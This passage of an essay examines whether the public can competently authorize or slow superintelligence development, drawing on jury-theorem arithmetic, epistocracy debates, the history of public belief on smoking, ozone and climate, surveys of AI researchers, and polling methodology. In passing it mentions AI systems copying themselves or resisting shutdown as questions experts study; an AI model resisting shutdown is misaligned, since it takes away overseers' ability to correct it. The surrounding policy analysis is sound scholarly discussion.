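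In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved a related result, now known as the jury theorem. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and every voter independently has the same chance of choosing the correct one. If that chance is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter's chance is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

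If 1,001 voters are each right with probability 0.51, the average number of correct votes is about 510, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority is wrong only if 500 or fewer voters are right, so it is right about 74 per cent of the time. With 10,001 such voters, it is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each voter is right with probability 0.49, the majority is right only about 26 per cent of the time with 1,001 voters and 2 per cent with 10,001.

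This would seem to answer Downs if voters erred independently, since each would need only enough information to do slightly better than a coin toss, not 20 hours of study. But real voters watch the same programmes and take cues from the same politicians, so their errors are not independent. Suppose the 1,001 voters belong to 11 blocs of 91 people, and everyone in a bloc votes the same way. If each bloc is right with probability 0.51, the majority is right about 53 per cent of the time, the same as if only 11 people had voted.

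When a misleading story reaches everyone, adding more voters doesn't correct the error. Suppose the news is sound on seven questions in ten, and each voter is right about 54 per cent of the time on those. On the other three the news is misleading, and each voter is right only 45 per cent of the time. Individual accuracy still averages about 51 per cent. But the majority in a large electorate will get the first seven questions right and the other three wrong, so its accuracy cannot rise much above 70 per cent, however many people vote. On a question such as whether companies can control superintelligence, most people depend on a handful of spokesmen, so a shared mistake is very likely.

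In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters make systematic, shared mistakes about which economic policies would serve their own aims, for instance by underestimating the benefits of foreign trade. His explanation, *rational irrationality*, goes a step beyond Downs. A comforting false belief usually harms the person who holds it, as when he buys a bad car out of patriotism, but in the voting booth it does him almost no harm, so he has little reason to check beliefs he enjoys holding. If the 900 coin-tossers shared such a bias and were right only 40 per cent of the time, the correct side would expect about 460 of the 1,000 votes and would nearly always lose, despite the 100 people who knew the answer.

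Brennan also cites the political scientist Scott Althaus, who used survey data to estimate what Americans would want if they had the same backgrounds but full political knowledge. These estimated preferences differed systematically from people's actual ones. This is good evidence that ignorance biases opinion, but weaker evidence of how it biases opinion on AI, where there is no agreed set of facts to test people on.

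Shared errors are a problem for experts too. If nine experts are each right 70 per cent of the time and judge independently, their majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the same studies and always agree, the panel is right only 70 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the majority of 1,001 independent voters who are each barely better than chance.

### Brennan's argument for restricting the vote

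Jason Brennan, a political philosopher, responds to voters' ignorance by advocating a mild form of *epistocracy*, a system in which political power depends on knowledge.

Brennan begins with three imaginary juries. The first ignores the trial and convicts anyway, the second convicts because its members believe a bizarre conspiracy theory, and the third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. He thinks that nobody has a duty to obey such verdicts and that a government would act unjustly by knowingly enforcing them, even if the defendant happened to be guilty. From this he derives a *competence principle*, under which it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through a decision made incompetently or by an incompetent body.

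Governments also make important decisions and impose them on people who cannot refuse. So the principle applies to officials and judges, and Brennan extends it to the voters who choose the government. He argues that many voters resemble one of the three juries, and that universal suffrage therefore violates the rights of everyone who has to live with the result, including children, who had no vote. He suggests that people should have to pass an exam on basic social science and the candidates before voting, much as they pass a test before driving.

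He concedes that an exam would be somewhat unjust, because reasonable people would disagree about where to set the pass mark. But he thinks it would be no worse than a minimum voting age, which also excludes some competent people, and much less unjust than enforcing the verdicts of incompetent juries. He admits he cannot show that an exam would lead to better government. A ruling party could use it to disqualify its opponents, so he proposes a trial in one relatively uncorrupt American state, such as New Hampshire.

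Applied to AI, his argument would rule out an ordinary referendum on superintelligence. Only people who understood the main facts could vote, and someone would have to decide which facts those were. An examiner who considered extinction a serious possibility might fail voters who had never heard of the risk, while one who considered it science fiction might leave it off the test.

The competence principle would be just as much of a problem for the companies. Strictly, it covers only decisions that someone enforces, and nobody enforces a company's decision to train a model. But Brennan defends the principle partly by saying that it is wrong to expose people to undue risk. His example is a doctor who prescribes whatever drug a witch doctor's alphabet soup spells. The doctor acts wrongly even if the drug is the right one. By the same reasoning, a company that built superintelligence by unreliable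 methods would have wronged people even if the system turned out to be safe.

By this principle, it would also be wrong for a legislature to ban something it did not understand, since courts would enforce the ban with prison sentences. Both sides therefore need decision-makers who have studied the subject. This is a reason to slow AI development if the time is used to make decision-makers competent.

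The jury analogy is the weakest part of the argument. A court can question 12 jurors and make them sit through the evidence, and the defendant's life may depend on their verdict alone. No government could question 100 million voters or make them study the evidence. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation*, a reply to Brennan, adds that restricting the vote cannot guarantee a competent decision either. It argues that political parties should bear the main burden, because voters can easily choose competently among parties with sound programmes. For AI, parties would do the technical work before an election and offer positions that a person could sensibly vote for without knowing how a model is trained.

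### Why knowing more does not confer authority

The philosopher David Estlund agrees with epistocrats that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which ones they are. But he denies that this knowledge gives those people a right to rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* he calls this mistake the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a nutritionist may know what you should eat without having the right to make you eat it.

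Brennan replies that he wants only to stop incompetent people from being bosses, not to make experts into bosses. The reply is fair, but excluding some voters leaves the rest with power over them, so he has to justify the exclusion to those he excludes.

Estlund's second objection is that this cannot be done. Like Rawls, he holds that the grounds for giving anyone political power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), he applies this requirement to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He says everyone should agree that a better-educated population would tend to govern itself more wisely. But giving more power to those who are already educated might not have the same effect, because they may share biases that cancel out the benefits of their education. If people who went to university were also more racist than average,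 for example, their extra votes could make policy worse.

This objection is especially strong for AI. People who could pass a demanding exam on frontier models would include a large share of those who build them, own stock in the companies or hope to work there. Those who passed would know more than other voters, but as a group they might still underestimate the risks.

In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that Estlund's argument fails against some forms of epistocracy. He offers another reason why expertise need not bring authority, because the available options may depend on who is choosing. For example, an international limit on training runs might be feasible if elected governments agreed to it but collapse if a panel of scientists tried to impose it. The panel then could not achieve the policy it considered ideal.

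Others argue that a broad group may reach better answers. Aristotle made a version of this point, and Estlund illustrates it with a college entrance test. The best student in a class would do worse alone than the top several working together, even though adding the others lowers the average ability. The political theorist Hélène Landemore goes further in *Democratic Reason* (2013), arguing that a large, varied group can outperform a small group of its most capable members, because capable people with similar training tend to get stuck in the same places. For example, a panel of machine-learning researchers might overlook an effect of a system on a hospital ward that a nurse would see immediately.

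Variety helps only when people talk to one another and recognise a good answer, and voters who never meet do neither. Its benefit also doesn't show that everyone should have an equal vote. Estlund notes that the experts could listen to the nurse and then vote without her. Landemore's argument supports including ordinary citizens in the discussions where policy is worked out more than it supports a mass referendum.

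### Existing institutions or new ones

Someone can oppose wider public participation in decisions about AI without wanting experts to rule. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, argues that such participation meets no real need for legitimacy, duplicates what democratic governments already do and uses up resources in ways that cause further injustice. He also thinks it creates moral blind spots and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that worry its supporters. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

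His claim about legitimacy bears most directly on authorization. According to Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, he holds that burdensome participation needs a special justification, such as coercion, pervasive effects on people's lives or involvement in a shared cooperative system. He thinks AI provides none of these. When a system helps a court sentence people, the state was already coercing them, and he attributes any pervasive effects to the surrounding society.

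Maas and Moreno Inglés reply to Himmelreich that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI, since hospitals, banks and courts use it. They add that designers build values into a system when, for example, they define what counts as fair. They agree with him that involving everyone would be neither feasible nor desirable, and favour representative groups with real power, including the power to refuse a system altogether. Whichever side is right about sentencing software, Himmelreich's argument does not carry over well to superintelligence, which both its supporters and its opponents expect to affect everybody.

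His point about duplication is harder to answer. If voters already elect a legislature, an extra public process has to contribute something that the legislature cannot. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, think it contributes a way of treating people as equals, whether or not it improves decisions. They cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. People did not think the algorithm fairer after an explanation of how it worked, but they did after they could discuss and change the division, although 80 per cent of the groups left it as it was. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge another possible explanation, that people trusted the division because experimenting had shown them there was no better one. Either way, the chance to change a decision did more to make people accept it than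 an explanation did, and a slowdown spent only on public information campaigns would miss that benefit.

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues go further in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (2025), treating eight common arguments against democratizing AI as misconceptions while accepting that the idea may have drawbacks. But Himmelreich's position is less opposed to public authorization than his title suggests, because a vote in Congress on whether to permit superintelligence would use the existing institutions that he wants to improve.

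### What experts can settle

Specialists are more likely to answer some questions about superintelligence correctly, such as whether a particular model can copy itself to another computer or resist being switched off. But other questions, such as how much risk of disaster a society should accept for faster medical research, depend on how people weigh safety against relief from illness, and a computer scientist's training gives her no special authority on that. The jury theorem doesn't apply to these questions either, since it assumes that one answer is correct.

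On the website of Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, Zimmermann warns against companies presenting political choices about AI as purely technical. The Commons committee that called for an AI safety bill similarly left ministers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The line between technical questions and value judgments is often blurred. A regulator that must stop "dangerous" models has to choose how strong the evidence of danger should be. If it demands near-certainty, it will allow some harmful systems, and if it acts on suspicion, it will block some useful ones. Legislators can make this choice easier by writing down which mistake they would rather make, and they can do that without understanding how the tests work.

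Experts also disagree about the facts, as surveys of AI researchers show. A government that wanted to defer to experts would first have to choose which ones, and that choice would largely determine the answer. Estlund, whom Brennan quotes, says that the trick is "knowing, and publicly justifying, which experts to rely on for which issues".

Many of the best-informed people also have money at stake. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) describes a class of "AI influencers", including researchers, technologists and policymakers, whose expertise, advocacy or commercial interests shape public debate and policy while the public has little say in the decisions. Staff at frontier companies know things about unreleased models that nobody outside can check. Legislatures therefore cannot do without their testimony, but they also need independent specialists with enough access to contradict it.

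Expert advice is easier to reconcile with democracy when elected politicians can dismiss the advisers. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) bases legitimacy on this kind of conditional authorization. It warns that the authorization would become unconditional if a superintelligent system guided political decisions, since nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgement. A parliament can now overrule its scientific advisers and sometimes does, occasionally with bad results. Before permitting anyone to build a machine that was right far more often than any of its members, it would have to consider, among other things, whether it could still overrule that machine.

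## How long scientific warnings take to become public belief

Voters can take scientists' word about a technical risk without studying it themselves, which is how most people came to believe that smoking causes lung cancer. But Americans took years to accept that warning, and the delays over smoking, the ozone layer and global warming give some idea of what slowing AI development by a year or two could achieve.

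### Smoking and lung cancer

In 1950, research teams in Britain and the United States published studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. According to the American Cancer Society's *The Study That Helped Spur the US Stop Smoking Movement*, Hammond and Horn found four years later that men who regularly smoked cigarettes had a considerably higher death rate than men who had never smoked. Parascandola (2001) found in *Cigarettes and the US Public Health Service in the 1950s* that the surgeon general (the federal government's chief public health doctor) and the Public Health Service's scientists had concluded by 1957 that smoking caused lung cancer.

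News of the research spread quickly. Duch, Tedin and Williams (2018), in *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking*, report that 82 per cent of Americans had heard of a possible link by January 1954, and 90 per cent by June. Far fewer believed it. The polling company Gallup asked whether smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, with these results in per cent:

| Poll | Yes | No | No opinion |
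|---|---|---|---|
| January 1954 | 39 | 29 | 27 |
| June–July 1957 | 50 | 24 | 26 |
| July 1958 | 44 | 30 | 26 |
| May 1960 | 50 | 28 | 21 |
| July 1963 | 53 | 22 | 25 |
| March 1964 | 62 | 17 | 21 |
| July 1969 | 67 | 12 | 17 |
| August 1977 | 81 | 11 | 9 |
| July 1990 | 94 | 3 | 2 |

Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding or because a few people gave other answers. Gallup's own tables differ from these by a point or more in some years, but the differences are not important.

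Belief in the link reached about half the country in 1957 and then barely changed for six years. As many people rejected the link in 1960 as in 1954. A secure majority accepted it in 1964, seven years after the government's scientists had reached their conclusion and 14 years after the first of these studies. In 1954 six cigarette manufacturers had set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which paid scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*. Nobody can say how much of the delay the committee caused. The 45 per cent of adults who smoked also had their own reasons to doubt the link.

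In January 1964 the surgeon general published a report by ten scientists, chosen after he gave the tobacco companies a chance to object to candidates. Belief rose by nine points between July 1963 and March 1964, compared with three points in the previous six years. No other event in that period explains the jump as well, though a poll series cannot prove the cause. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain could be plenty if a report of similar authority came out in that time, but might change very little otherwise.

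Congress acted soon after the report. In 1965 it passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act, which put warnings on all cigarette packs (Marist Poll), and in 1970 it banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. According to Gallup, the smoking rate did not start falling steadily until after 1972. Stricter measures took much longer to win support, and in 1987 only 17 per cent of Americans wanted to ban smoking completely in workplaces.

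### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Within months the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission to ban CFC spray cans immediately (*Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). Manufacturers defended their products and called for more research (*Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere*, Physics Today, 1975).

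*Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology, shows that some authorities acted against CFCs without waiting for certainty. Oregon banned CFC sprays in June 1975. A month later the commission turned down the petition for lack of evidence. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the theory but advised the government to postpone regulation. Two federal agencies proposed to phase out CFC sprays the next month anyway. In 1978, four years after the original paper, the United States banned the gases in nonessential sprays.

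Cheap substitutes made this much easier. In a Nevada hearing, a supporter of a state ban said that manufacturers could use another gas and repackage the cans (Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975)). Spray cans used half of all CFCs made in the United States in 1977, so the ban could remove a large source at little cost. Companies kept using CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, according to EBSCO.

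Those other uses, and production abroad, continued until a visible harm appeared. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Industry denied responsibility, with the Reagan administration's support, but within two years experts were convinced and television viewers had seen coloured maps of the hole, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026). In 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol to phase out production gradually.

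Accurate public belief played a small part in this. Years after the 1978 ban, Americans still thought that spray cans were a major source of CFCs, according to a Roper poll reported in Oil & Gas Journal's *Myth information*. Many people also confused the ozone hole with global warming. They understood that something in the air was dangerous and that governments could stop it, which was enough for an international agreement. This supports slowing AI development to give legislatures time more than it supports slowing it until the whole public understands.

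### Global warming

In 1979 a National Academy panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C. According to the American Institute of Physics, most climate scientists by then expected warming to become evident around 2000. Public awareness grew far more slowly than it had with smoking. In 1981, 38 per cent of American adults had heard of the greenhouse effect, and by September 1988 only 58 per cent had.

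Even that rise depended on the weather. In June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate hearing he had "99% confidence" that a long-term warming trend was under way. Senator Timothy Wirth's staff had deliberately scheduled the hearing for summer, and the temperature outside reached a record high. American newspapers published ten times as many articles on warming that year as in 1987.

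Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* has a series on the cause of warming that begins in 2001, when majorities of Democrats (72 per cent), independents (59 per cent) and Republicans (52 per cent) blamed pollution from human activities. About half of Americans had not heard of the problem in early 1988, so majority belief must have formed between nine and 22 years after the 1979 Charney report.

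The share of people blaming human activity for climate change then stopped growing. It was 50 per cent in 2010, 68 per cent in 2017 and 64 per cent in March 2026. Over a similar length of time, from 1957 to 1981, belief in the link between smoking and cancer rose from 50 to 83 per cent. On climate change, the share rose to 90 per cent among Democrats but fell to 28 per cent among Republicans, widening the gap between the parties from 20 points to 62.

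Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. In April 2026, *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) found that 59 per cent of Americans thought warming was mostly human-caused. When Pew Research Center asked people to choose among three statements, only 48 per cent picked the one that blamed human activity, according to *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) by NCSE, an American organisation that defends science teaching. Forty-seven years after Charney, there may still be no majority that blames human activity on a strict measure.

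Organised doubt was part of the reason. Corporations and conservatives spent large sums spreading it, and American news media did not report clearly until about 2005 that scientists had settled the main dispute. But cigarette companies had spread doubt too, and they eventually lost the argument. Climate policy also threatened whole industries that had no cheap substitute, and it required government intervention, which the American right was coming to oppose. Once people could guess someone's view of warming from their party, further evidence did little to change the overall share of people who believed in it.

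Members of Congress introduced about 32 climate bills in 1988, but Congress has never passed a general limit on greenhouse gases. Its largest climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, relied mainly on subsidies. The Trump administration has since taken steps to undo previous administrations' climate work.

### Telling people that scientists agree

In a Big Think post, the communication scholar Matthew Nisbet argued that support for climate policy would stay weak as long as the public was confused about what experts thought. As of the April 2026 survey, only 54 per cent of Americans knew that most scientists think warming is happening, and 25 per cent thought scientists disagreed a lot about it.

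According to the *gateway belief model*, which builds on this observation, people who learn how many scientists agree become more likely to think that warming is happening, that humans cause it and that it is worrying, and these beliefs increase their support for public action. Sander van der Linden, Leiserowitz and two colleagues tested the model on 1,104 Americans in 2015. They told some participants that 97 per cent of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening, and measured everyone's beliefs before and after. People who saw the message raised their estimate of the agreement, and those whose estimate rose tended to change the other beliefs too.

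In *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* (2017), Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, reanalysed the data and found that people who had read the message did not have significantly different views on climate change, or significantly greater support for action, than people who had not. He argued that the statistical model had hidden the lack of an effect. The researchers replied that the theory predicts an indirect effect, through people's estimates of scientific agreement, and that comparing the two groups in a modest sample could easily miss it.

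Larger tests support a position between the two. A 2022 meta-analysis by van Stekelenburg and colleagues, covering climate change, vaccination and genetically modified food, found that messages about scientific agreement raised perceived agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the facts by 0.12. In 2024, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues tested a message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. It raised perceived agreement by 0.47 standard deviations and beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10, but did not directly increase support for public action. If half of a population already believed something, a rise of 0.06 would mean that about two more people in every hundred believed it.

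So people readily learn what scientists think but change their own minds only slightly. A single message in an experiment is also much weaker than the 1964 report, which was in the news for weeks. Kahan's deeper objection is that people's views on climate change show which group they belong to. In a 2012 study, he and his colleagues found that the Americans who scored highest on science and numeracy were the most divided about climate risk. If that happened with AI, a better-informed public might also be more divided.

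### What AI researchers believe

All of these cases began with a finding that most specialists came to accept, but there is no equivalent finding for AI. The best-known evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance.

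Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought many of the questions assumed the perspective of people already worried about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that researchers received four differently worded questions and gave similar answers, with a median of 5 per cent on three and 10 per cent on the other. One odd phrase is therefore unlikely to have produced the result. This does not fully answer Dietterich, because all four questions presented an extreme outcome and asked for a number.

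AI researchers seldom mention extinction when they answer in their own words. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey with open-ended questions, in which researchers named misinformation, job losses and surveillance. The site is unsigned. Its headline also goes too far, because someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance might well name misinformation first, as a harm that is already happening.

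Experts are also divided. Severin Field surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried were also the least familiar with the main ideas of AI safety, such as the claim that systems with very different goals would all have a reason to avoid being shut down. They may be less worried because they know less about the subject, or they may not have read about it because they find it implausible. The sample is too small to settle the matter. Still, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

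Support for AI safety research is among the closest things to a consensus in the surveys. In 2022, 69 per cent of researchers wanted society to give it more priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* A campaign could accurately tell the public that about half of the researchers surveyed put the chance of an extinction-level disaster at 5 per cent or more. But the gateway experiments tested a message of near-unanimity, so they are a poor guide to how people would respond to this one.

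### A public more worried than the experts

Scientists were alarmed about smoking and climate change before the public was. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, found the opposite for AI. In 2024 they surveyed 5,410 American adults for Pew, along with 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences. Among the public, 51 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 per cent of the experts. In the same survey, 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56 per cent of the experts. Public concern was almost unchanged in Pew's 2026 survey.

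If people deferred to these experts, they would worry less. This is a problem for the argument that a slowdown would let the public catch up with specialists, because a public that caught up might see less reason to slow down. But the expert sample represents only the people who answered, and their views seem to vary by employer. Among experts at universities, 60 per cent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those in private companies. Building AI also doesn't make someone an authority on how it will affect jobs or friendships, which worry the public much more than the experts.

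On other subjects the gap disappears or reverses. Two-thirds of the public and 70 per cent of the experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Experts were almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62 against 33 per cent), so public belief may show the usual lag behind expert opinion there. About six in ten adults and 56 per cent of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. A legislature could act on that shared view without waiting for either group to persuade the other.

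General worry is also easier to produce than belief in a particular danger. In 1981, when pollsters described changes in the weather caused by carbon dioxide, nearly two-thirds of Americans called the problem somewhat or very serious, though most people had not yet heard of the greenhouse effect. Canadians who were asked what caused climate change split about evenly between industrial pollution, nuclear tests and space exploration. Worry about AI in 2024 may be firmer, since many people use the technology. But concern about AI in daily life is very different from a view on whether companies can control superintelligence, and Pew did not ask either group in its survey to choose between building superintelligence and refusing to.

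The parties were still fairly close on AI regulation in 2024, when 64 per cent of Democrats and 55 per cent of Republicans worried more about too little regulation than too much. In 2001 the gap between them on the cause of global warming was more than twice as wide, and it tripled over the next quarter of a century of argument.

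## How to tell a considered opinion from a passing answer

Some of the Americans who told Pew in 2024 that they worried more about too little AI regulation than too much had probably thought about the subject for years, while others may not have considered it until Pew asked. The third step of the democratic argument for a slowdown, that opinion settles, depends on how many people are in each group.

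A *considered opinion* is a view that someone holds after hearing the main facts and counter-arguments, and still gives when a pollster asks again. A *non-attitude* is a survey answer that a person with no prior view makes up on the spot. A single answer can't show which it is, so researchers ask the same people again, change the question, mention a drawback, or estimate what people would think if they knew more.

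### Asking the same people again

The political scientist Philip Converse studied a survey in which the same Americans were interviewed three times between 1956 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 who would have done so by chance. Their party loyalty was much steadier. Converse estimated from votes in Congress that about 18 congressmen in 20 would have taken the same side both times.

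People's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as their answers in 1958 did. If they had been changing their minds gradually, the 1958 answers should have been the better predictor. Converse concluded in 1964 that some people held fixed views and that nearly everyone else answered at random each time.

Suppose a yes-or-no question splits the public evenly, and 30 per cent of people switch sides between two interviews. Suppose also that everyone either has a fixed view or answers at random. Only random answerers can switch, and each has a one-in-two chance of doing so, which means they make up 60 per cent of the public. The other 40 per cent hold a real view. As many people move from yes to no as from no to yes, so the total stays at 50–50, and a newspaper that compared the two polls would report that opinion was steady.

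A third interview can test this model. If it is right, 30 per cent of people will also give different answers in the first and third interviews. If instead everyone had a 30 per cent chance of changing their mind between one interview and the next, 42 per cent would.

The model almost perfectly fitted answers to the question of whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity. It fitted the other questions less well, and Converse suspected that a few people really were changing their minds on those. He also found that people who had raised a subject without prompting gave much more stable answers on it.

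Others blamed inconsistent answers on the questions. In 1975 Christopher Achen estimated in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* that vague questions and answer categories explained nearly all the inconsistency in the main earlier study. Someone who slightly favours regulating AI might choose "somewhat agree" in March and "neither" in June without having changed her mind. Some later researchers reduced this error by averaging answers to several questions on the same topic, and argued that most people hold stable views on broad issues. Other scholars remain sceptical, but a single question about AI is clearly a poor measure of anyone's view.

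Most surveys that track opinion on AI question new people each time, so they can't show whether individuals give the same answer twice. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a researcher's self-funded poll, which recruits a different 11 Americans each day. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) excluded anyone who had taken an earlier survey. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a Swiss study, compared 1,514 people in early 2022 with a separate sample of 1,488 in mid-2023.

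The most useful exception is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, whose pollsters interviewed 1,241 adults in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The report gives correlations between the two sets of answers, where 1 would mean that the first answer predicted the second perfectly and 0 that it didn't predict it at all. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for building data centers nearby.

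If Converse's model held, and random answers were spread like everyone else's, the correlation would equal the share of people with fixed views, and about 36 per cent of people would be answering at random about AI's impact. The true share could be higher, because the calculation covers only 1,089 people and apparently leaves out those who were not sure, and because four months is a much shorter gap than Converse's two years. But the correlation for how often people had used AI in the past month was also only 0.66. People know their own habits fairly well, so part of the instability must come from real changes in use or careless answering, rather than from having nothing to report.

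The Annenberg Public Policy Center published no such figure for its question on regulation. Its *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) calls views on regulation stable. The share who thought the government had done too little went from 65 to 68 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. But the total is also stable in the example where 60 per cent of people answer at random, so a stable total doesn't show that individuals kept the same views.

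Opposition to local data centers rose from 49 to 61 per cent over the same months. Many people must have changed their minds, because random answering could not produce a shift that large in one direction. Protesters had been campaigning against data centers in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large ones.

Other panels have followed the same people for longer. Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues (2026), in *Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI*, surveyed 8,806 people in six European countries three times and found that those who trusted political institutions, especially the European Union, were more positive about AI. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people became both less positive and less negative about AI over more than a year, while they reported depending on it more. The sample is small, but the result suggests that views can weaken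 over time as well as settle.

### Changing the question

Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that most people have reasons for both sides of an issue, and answer from whichever come to mind when the pollster asks. This would explain why people can have opinions and still give unstable answers.

A woman might have ten thoughts about AI, six in favour of a slowdown and four against. If one of them comes to mind at random each time she is asked, and she answers accordingly, she will support a slowdown 60 per cent of the time. She will give the same answer on two occasions only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). That is close to the 50 per cent expected from random answers, although she has thought about the subject and leans towards one side.

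Zaller and Feldman's figures come from interviews with the same Americans in January and June 1980. Between 45 and 55 per cent gave the same answer both times, compared with about 30 per cent expected by chance. But on relations with Russia, only about 13 per cent switched between wanting cooperation and wanting a tougher line. The others who changed their answers moved to or from the middle or "unsure".

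Their theory also explains why the order of questions matters. In a Cold War experiment, 37 per cent of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. Interviewers first asked another group whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured, and 73 per cent of that group were then willing to admit communist ones. The earlier question had presumably made people think about fairness.

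People will give opinions on things that don't exist. When George Bishop, a political scientist, asked people whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a third gave a firm opinion, although the researchers had invented the act, according to the University of Cincinnati's news item *Vanity Fair* (2019). In one experiment, Bishop and his colleagues let people say that they hadn't thought much about the issue, and the share with an opinion fell from 24 to 4 per cent (HuffPost).

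Polls on AI vary in whether they let people answer "not sure". In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults whether the growing use of AI made them more excited, more concerned or equally both. It did not offer "not sure" as an option, and only 1 per cent gave no answer. In the same survey, Pew did offer that option when it asked whether the United States or China was ahead in developing AI, and 33 per cent chose it.

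Annenberg's polls show a similar contrast. In early 2026, only 1 per cent were unsure whether the government had regulated AI too little or too much, but 33 per cent were unsure whether Washington or the states should take the lead. Americans readily call for more regulation, but many have not decided who should do it. In the Swiss surveys, fewer than 2 per cent chose "I don't know" when asked about AI making decisions such as granting loans or releasing prisoners. Those questions were concrete, but the researchers had told people to disregard "unrealistic systems that surpass human intelligence", so the results don't bear on superintelligence.

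Pollsters have also tested different wordings of the same question. In April 2023, after a widely reported open letter called for a six-month pause on some AI development, YouGov asked three groups of Americans about the idea. Support was 58 per cent in the group asked a plain question, 61 per cent in the group told about support for a pause, and 60 per cent in the group told about both support and opposition. Another organisation, Rethink Priorities, said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter instead of more than 1,000, and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, a report on elite Chinese students' views of AI. The lower support may also be due to the 20 per cent whom Rethink Priorities recorded as neutral.

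A majority supported the pause in every version, whereas changing the order of questions nearly doubled support for admitting communist reporters. But the pause polls are from 2023, and someone who supports a six-month pause on some kinds of AI might oppose a permanent ban on superintelligence.

Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI by asking people how far they agreed, from 1 to 7, with two statements in favour and one against. Someone who answered 6 to everything would get 6, 6 and, because the opposing statement was reverse-scored, 2. That averages about 4.7, so they would still count as a mild supporter of a slowdown. The paper measured support for banning advanced AI with three statements in favour and none against. The same person would score 6 on that scale, so the scale probably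 overstates support for a ban.

Arguments unrelated to safety can also change opinions about regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans for *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. People who read that AI was good for the environment became less supportive of regulating it and more supportive of subsidies, as Zaller and Feldman would expect.

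### Estimating what informed people would think

A person can give the same answer for years, however pollsters phrase the question, and still be badly misinformed. The most direct way to find out what people would think if they knew more is to inform them and ask again, as deliberative polls do. Researchers can also estimate these informed opinions from ordinary surveys.

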